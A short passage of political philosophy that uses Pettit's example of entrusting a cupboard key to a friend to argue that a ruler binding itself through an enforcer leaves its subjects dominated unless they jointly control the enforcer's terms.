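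Whether self-binding answers the objection therefore depends on who controls the binding. In an example of Pettit's, discussed by Simpson and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. He can interfere with her, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms. A ruler that builds an enforcer to restrain itself is in her position, but its subjects are not, because they neither set the terms nor hold the key. They would be free in Pettit's sense only if they could decide together what the enforcer must do, and then they could overrule the ruler.
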